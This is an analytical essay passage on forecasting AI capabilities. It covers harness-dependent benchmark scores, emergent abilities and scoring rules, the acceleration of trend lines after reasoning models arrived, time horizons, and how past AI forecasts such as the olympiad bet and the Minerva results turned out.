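People can also improve results without retraining the model. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts at a task. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published a striking comparison of two harnesses. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more for needing fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on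 ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores for each setting of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. On games solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and were 3.7 times as fast.

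OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these two changes.

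OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports OpenAI's explanation. This is the clearest example in AI of the change Yudkowsky described. Astra never scored above 62.7% in the Standard harness, even with more reasoning effort, but it scored 96.7% with different software and no reasoning effort.

ARC Prize still treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface. OpenAI answers that tests should use the settings customers use. Both positions are reasonable. Keeping the harness fixed makes sense for measuring progress from one model to the next, while using the best harness available makes sense for forecasting what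 people will be able to do with AI.

Comparing models run on different harnesses gives badly inflated figures. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage, like much other coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points came from changing the model under the same harness, and the other 37 came from also changing the harness and its reasoning setting.

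Harnesses usually matter less than this. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models on office tasks in five harnesses and found a typical gap of 8.6 points between a model's best and worst harness.

Some of that gap is chance, because the best and worst of five scores would differ even if the harnesses were equally good. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on 15 customer-service tasks, changing the harness moved one model's result by as much as four tasks, though differences of about two could come from noise in a single trial. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds real effects for particular pairs of model and harness, but no harness that is consistently best. It also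 cites a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when researchers connected it to the benchmark properly. A low score can therefore be due mostly to a bad connection rather than to the model or the harness.

### Other ways to use a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews a wider range of such improvements, including better prompts, web browsing and choosing among several answers. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A program that can check answers, for example by running tests on computer code, can then pick a correct one. Without such a program, most of the gain from repeated attempts disappears.

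To compare these techniques, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. The extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The estimates come from published results instead of new experiments, and each applies only to the tasks that the technique helps with.

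The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of that growth and a twentyfold gain about two years. Neither is close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. But two years is a large error in a forecast of whether a particular model will pass a particular test, and the technique that produces the gain may arrive after the model is released.

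### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some jumps appear when the method and the software stay the same and only the size of the model changes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

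Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, its chance of success is p¹⁰:

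| Accuracy per step | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 80% lifts the score in the second column to only 11%. Raising it from 80% to 95%, half as large an improvement, lifts the score to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, and the improvement became smooth. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

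"Mirage" is a slightly misleading word, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. If the task requires ten correct steps, the jump from 11% to 60% is a real jump in usefulness, but it is predictable. A forecaster can calculate that half the answers will be correct once accuracy per step reaches 93.3% (the tenth root of 0.5), and can extrapolate accuracy per step from its current 80% to estimate when that will happen.

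Changing the score doesn't remove every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues also found that asking models to write out a chain of thought helped only those above a certain size. The benefit of this method depends on scale, as the transformer's does, so someone who had tried it only on small models would have given it up.

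### Predicting these gains in advance

One way to predict a gain is to measure small success rates more precisely. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and even after a tenfold improvement to 1%, it would still score zero more than a third of the time. Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) avoided these zero scores by letting small models try each problem until they succeeded, often after a great many attempts. Those success rates rose smoothly enough that the researchers could predict a larger model's score on programming problems before training it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) similarly describes predicting the model's success rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

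Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) instead gave small models extra training on the task itself, which made the jump appear at a smaller scale. Using this shift, they could sometimes predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much compute, or about a year ahead at the growth rate above. None of these techniques works everywhere. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) reported that scores on particular tasks followed a simple trend with scale in only 39% of the cases they examined.

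The benchmarks on which models do worst are the hardest to forecast. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model in their data scored near the bottom. A score of zero shows the model is below the level required, but not how far below. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that present failure is weak evidence about timing, although here the reason is that the test is too coarse, not that a method is missing.

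All these predictions also assume that developers will train larger models in much the same way as smaller ones. They can make a jump predictable when it comes from the score, and sometimes when it comes from scale, but no number of experiments on LSTMs would have predicted the transformer.

### Which jumps belong to the method

The rise from 11% to 60% on a ten-step task looks sudden because of how the task is scored, and the same improvement looks gradual when each step is scored separately. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort came from the software, since ARC Prize tested the same model at the same setting. The growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs came from the training method, though developers needed far more compute to get most of that advantage.

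The 55-point difference between Sol and Astra in the Standard harness is harder to explain. Both models were run in the same harness and scored the same way, so the difference comes from the models, but the test can't show how much of it is due to new training methods, better data or more compute. Finding out would require retraining one of the models with a single change, and hardly anyone could afford to do that with a model this large.

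## What AI trend lines show when methods change

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released their own within six months. Researchers measured models before and after this change, so their results can be used to test whether a new method breaks a trend. If extrapolation already allows for new methods, progress should have continued at about the old rate.

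### How developers train a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model. Developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out a chain of thought every time. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

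In a simple version of the method, a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and each attempt is weighted by its score minus the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If only one succeeds, it counts as +0.94, so rare successes on hard problems affect the model most. Nobody has to write out the solutions, but a program must be able to check the answers, which matters for interpreting the trend lines.

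### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark makes a poor long-run record, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built on the work of Ho and colleagues, combines dozens of them. It assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the sigmoid from earlier, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

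Epoch sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines every other score. In one edition, a version of GPT-5 mini rated about 142 scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set, according to Epoch AI. Epoch adds tests as models master the old ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 new tests in July, seven of which feed the index. The formula doesn't include dates, so a straight line over time is a finding rather than a product of the method.

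### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. But the best-fitting date for the change is 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The 90% range for that date ends on 19 August, which is also before that model's release.

Part of the explanation is that Epoch required the two lines to meet. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, fits separate lines, which rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A fit that forces the lines to meet will therefore tend to date the change before September, even if nothing happened until then.

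Reasoning training probably isn't the whole explanation, because models without it also began improving faster. In Epoch's table, the top score among these models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in the less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, so the slow start may be partly noise, but something besides reasoning training still seems to have been improving models in 2024.

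The jump in level was small. The o1-mini model scored 6.6 points above the previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out 12 weeks earlier. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 1.1 years. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the 0.2 years between the two releases, which leaves a discontinuity of about 0.9 years, far below the group's threshold of ten years.

The change of slope mattered much more. Extended to September 2026, the line for the older models would have reached about 145. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, about three and a half years ahead of the old trend. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, the index rose by about 16 points a year. Updating the trend gave a much closer forecast. Epoch's line for reasoning models put the record at 165.3 on the day Astra came out, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8.

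The size of the old trend's error also depends on where the trend starts. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the start of September 2024, using a history that reaches back before GPT-4, and found that the forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. They also tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under the twofold threshold they had set for a detection.

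Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It fits eight kinds of curve to early data from four measures, checks each curve against later results, and repeats this as the data grow. The measures are the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. On the first three, the best forecasts came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

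WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily fail to show up in its data.

### The same base model with and without reasoning

Two DeepSeek models allow something closer to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, in December 2024, and a month later released R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% ranges don't overlap. The gain equals about a year of progress at the old rate.

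Extra training compute can't account for much of R1's improvement over V3. Epoch's estimates imply that R1 took about 18% more training compute, which would normally add less than one point, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability grows with compute. R1 also uses more compute for each answer because it writes a long chain of thought first, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the training and the longer answers.

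The gain was smaller on METR's measure. V3 had a time horizon of 18 minutes and R1 had 27, which is only about four months of progress if horizons double every seven months, and the margins of error overlap widely. The comparison is good evidence that reasoning training can produce a jump, but it doesn't explain why progress stayed faster afterwards. Developers could have kept improving the new method for two years, or other things could have sped up at the same time.

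### Time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon by running it on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have already done against the clock. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, the model will complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. In this example, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

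The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The first and last rows below come from METR's table of January 2026, and the middle one from Globaia, a site that republishes METR's data:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 129 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The last figure is the least reliable. It rests on the fewest models, and in March 2026 METR corrected a modelling problem that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Later estimates are mostly close to four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic estimated about four.

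The capability index gives a similar result. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with capability. By their formula, a gain of 14 index points a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months, and a gain of 6 points a year to it doubling about every nine months.

Time horizons also started rising before reasoning models arrived. On METR's older set of tasks, the horizon was 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and still under 7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes that June. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 22 minutes in September, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October. The margins of error are wide, but a forecaster with these figures in late 2024 would have had little reason to think reasoning was the important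 change.

METR's chart can't show whether the faster rate has lasted through Astra. The January update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. When a model completes almost all of these, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time is longer than most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a few results. For this reason, METR distrusts measurements above 16 hours, a level Claude Mythos Preview had already reached when METR tested it in March.

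### Why single benchmarks leap

Some individual scores rose much more abruptly than the index. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, on the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

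The sigmoid explains how this can happen while capability rises steadily. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.35, and let the index rise by 14 points a year:

| Time | Index | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 146 | 0.7% |
| 6 months | 153 | 8% |
| 12 months | 160 | 50% |
| 18 months | 167 | 92% |
| 24 months | 174 | 99% |

The score rises 84 percentage points in the middle year, although the model improves no faster than before. Scores on new benchmarks are especially likely to jump because designers choose tasks that current models can't do, so almost every new benchmark starts at the flat bottom of its curve. A jump on one test barely moves the index, because the index is fitted to many tests at once and a rise from 8% to 92% equals 14 points on its scale.

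FrontierMath fits this account well. For the score to rise from 5% to 97.6%, α × (C − D) has to grow by 6.65. The record on the index rose by about 19.5 points over the same period, so α would have to be about 0.34. Epoch tested two small models, about three index points apart, on the easier levels of FrontierMath. They scored 8% and 19%, which implies an α of about 0.31. This check is rough because it uses only two models, but it suggests that steady progress could have produced the whole rise.

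Part of the gain may come from corrections to the test, because a correct solution can be marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and it reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Astra's score is from the corrected version, and the earlier 5% is from the original.

ARC-AGI-3 fits less neatly:

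| Model | Date of release | Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% |

Sol and Opus 5 are half a point apart on the index, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so no single curve relating the two scores can fit both models. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, which may explain some of the difference, and the companies may have trained for different skills. Someone forecasting ARC-AGI-3 scores from the index would have been right to expect a large jump but could easily have picked the wrong model to make it.

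### More money, or easier tests

Higher spending is the obvious alternative explanation for the steeper slope, since more revenue pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

But training compute was already growing fast before 2024, and steady growth can't explain a change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 4 index points. Raising the slope from 6 to 14 points a year would then require compute to grow another 7-fold each year on top of the existing 4-fold or so, for a total of roughly 30-fold. Globaia, using Epoch's data, puts actual growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from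 Meta's Llama models and may not hold for reasoning models, but it would have to be far too low for training compute to explain the change.

Spending could still have helped in other ways. Epoch points out that, within a few months, developers had models use more computation to answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and taught models to write reasoning tokens. The trend lines can't separate the effects of these changes. Revenue growth in 2025 and 2026 is also weak evidence about what caused the bend in 2024, because it is partly a result of better models.

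The other rival explanation is that models improved mainly on the things benchmarks test. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that benchmarks become less useful when their questions leak into training data or when developers optimise for them.

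Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee useful work. Finding out whether usefulness has grown more slowly than the index would require testing older models on the same tasks.

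*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, makes the more basic objection that the distance between two points on the index depends on its formula, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as one from 130 to 140. Stretching the top of the scale would make progress look faster, and compressing it could remove the bend. This objection applies less to the time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work. The time horizon bends too, but its tasks are also mostly software tasks that a program can check.

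Reasoning probably explains a large part of the faster slope in mathematics and programming. The DeepSeek pair shows a gain from the method itself, and spending on training looks too small to explain the rest. The case is much weaker for work that is hard to check, and the early gains of 2024 still need another explanation.

### Readings from November 2026

Newer data suggest the slope may have changed again. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index, but have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and quotes METR as confident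 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR guesses that about 80% of the speed-up by October came from using AI in research, though it calls this very uncertain. If so, AI is a new method that helps researchers find other new methods. A researcher with an AI assistant can run more experiments in a week, much as Yudkowsky's graduate could do more with the software libraries of 2017.

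However, the evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

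Anthropic was also catching up. In late September 2025 its best public model was three points below the record on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 it held the record. A company that is catching up improves faster than the field without speeding up the field, which may be one reason Epoch's own trend line hardly bent before September.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. Epoch's September trend line gives 168 for mid-November, so Fable was about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of the 90% range. The comparison is rough because Epoch had refitted the index since September. The refit moved GPT-4 from 126 to 122, and a four-point shift at the top of the scale would account for most of Fable's six-point lead.

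The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. If it was a single step, later records should run parallel to the September line, a few points above it. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the gap should keep widening. We can't tell which is happening from one new record, but we could from several more over the next year.

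## How past forecasts fared when methods changed

Forecasters can't revise a published, dated probability after the event, as they can a trend line. The dates for several such forecasts about AI have now passed. Some forecasts were far too low and some far too high, and a few are documented well enough to tell whether a new method caused the error.

### A contest about four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. They gave a full range of probabilities for each. The first forecasts came out like this:

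| Benchmark | Task | Central forecast, June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems with no answers to choose from | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | Labelling pictures that someone has changed to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

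The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than forecast.

When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The crowd expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. The 2022 result came almost three years earlier than the crowd expected.

The prizes averaged only about $20 a question, so perhaps the participants didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

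### How Minerva solved half the problems

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt, published the MATH benchmark in March 2021. Extrapolating from the models they tested, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, and concluded that the field would probably need better algorithms. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. The extrapolation may have been accurate for the method they tested, but it was no help in predicting Minerva's score.

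Google Research's *Minerva* lists what changed. Google took PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva saw a few worked examples before each problem and wrote out a chain of thought. It made many attempts and gave the most common answer. The scores show how much these ingredients contributed:

| Model | Adjustable numbers | MATH score |
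|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% |
| Small Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% |
| Small Minerva with voting | 8 billion | 25.4% |
| Large Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% |
| Large Minerva with voting | 540 billion | 50.3% |

The small Minerva model scored higher on MATH than a PaLM model 67 times its size, and with voting it scored twice what the crowd had forecast. So the forecasters could have predicted model sizes correctly and still been badly wrong about MATH scores.

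Voting helps because correct answers agree, while wrong ones tend to vary. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and no single wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 19 times and the most common wrong one about 3 times, so the vote is almost always correct. But if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, the vote is wrong about five times in six, which is worse than a single attempt.

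*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Minerva, reports that extra training on MATH-style problems improved PaLM significantly but didn't improve Minerva at all. Minerva's training on technical text seems to have replaced this extra step.

Most of this was unknown in August 2021. Researchers showed in November 2021 and January 2022 that writing out steps helps large language models, and they published the voting method in March 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that a small model became less accurate when it wrote out its steps before answering, so a forecaster who thought of this idea would have found evidence against it.

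A new method also accounts for roughly 7.5 of the 10.4 points by which the crowd's MMLU forecast was too low. DeepMind's Gopher, trained by the old rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, scored 60.0%. Chinchilla used about the same compute but followed Hoffmann and colleagues' corrected rule, and it set the record of 67.5%.

Luck also contributed to the size of the MATH miss. Google released Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited a day, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

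### The next round went better

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), his review of the results, reports that the best MATH score was then 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did.

Hypermind's forecasters did worst. Their central forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned them that this was too low, because combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would give about 74% without any new method.

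Steinhardt also wrote down where he expected the gains on MATH to come from, so he could check his reasons as well as his number. He guessed afterwards that the improvement of about 18 points broke down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Training the model on its own correct worked solutions | 8 |
| A larger model | 5 |
| A better balance between model size and text | 4 |
| More training text | 2 |
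| Less text specifically about mathematics | −1 |

These figures are rough, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data. If they are about right, around two-thirds of the gain came from better methods, and Steinhardt still forecast it well. He had listed most of the factors in advance, but forgot that newer models would train on more text and that a new model could be worse in some respects.

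Methods mattered in both years, but in 2021 the important ones had not yet been published. By July 2022 they had been, and somebody only needed to combine them. Two benchmarks over two years are too few to prove that this is why the second forecast succeeded, but the explanation fits what Steinhardt wrote at the time.

### The olympiad bet

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Contestants at this competition for school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano started below 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten years of problems and noticing that four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano recorded the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

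In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. The competition's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to a comment on the bet, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

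Christiano had worked out beforehand how much losing should count against his view. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (0.92/0.84). It would take about eight failed predictions at those odds to cancel one success, so a single surprising win is stronger evidence than a single quiet year, though it still doesn't settle much.

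Before losing the olympiad bet, Christiano said that a loss would raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said it would tell him little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He deserves some credit for saying this in advance. His reasoning still looks sound, so the olympiad result probably doesn't refute smooth progress in those fields.

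The path to gold also fits Christiano's view fairly well, because a slightly worse version came first. A year earlier, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. The scores rose in steps, but the method changed. The 2024 systems worked mostly in a formal language that a computer can check, while the 2025 models wrote prose.

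In a second forecast, Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. To avoid arguments, he set a rule for choosing that problem. In 2024 AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five contestants fully solved, but under the rule the hardest problem was Problem 3. In 2025 it was Problem 6, which neither company's system solved. So this forecast held up, though in 2024 that was because of its wording.

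### A tournament with 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test between June and October 2022. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Some participants were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record on many kinds of questions.

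Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

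This was partly because the forecasters didn't keep up with the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had reached, or was about to reach, 50% in 2022. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to their missing Minerva and notes that they may have run short of time. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

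The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So a general habit of underestimating technology doesn't explain the misses on AI.

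Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that simply continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even it did not clearly beat the program. This is weaker support for extrapolation than it looks, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where continuing the trend is hard to beat. It is also little evidence about questions like the olympiad, which had no trend to continue.

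### From brains to a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", was the most detailed forecast of AGI from this period. She estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI and when somebody could afford that much.

She based the first step on several comparisons with biology. The simplest takes the brain to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which over the billion seconds of a childhood and early adulthood comes to 10²⁴. Cotra gave this one little weight, because a newborn brain has already had the benefit of evolution. At the other extreme, she counted the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. Her most heavily weighted comparisons assumed a neural network roughly as large as the brain, for which

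training compute = operations per second × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

An example might last a second if the task gives immediate feedback, or years if the network has to learn long-term planning. Hour-long examples require 3,600 times as much compute as one-second examples. Cotra combined the comparisons into one wide distribution of the compute needed.

For the second step, Cotra forecast the price of computation, how much companies would spend, and how much algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI means AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Her readers mostly treat it as close to AGI.

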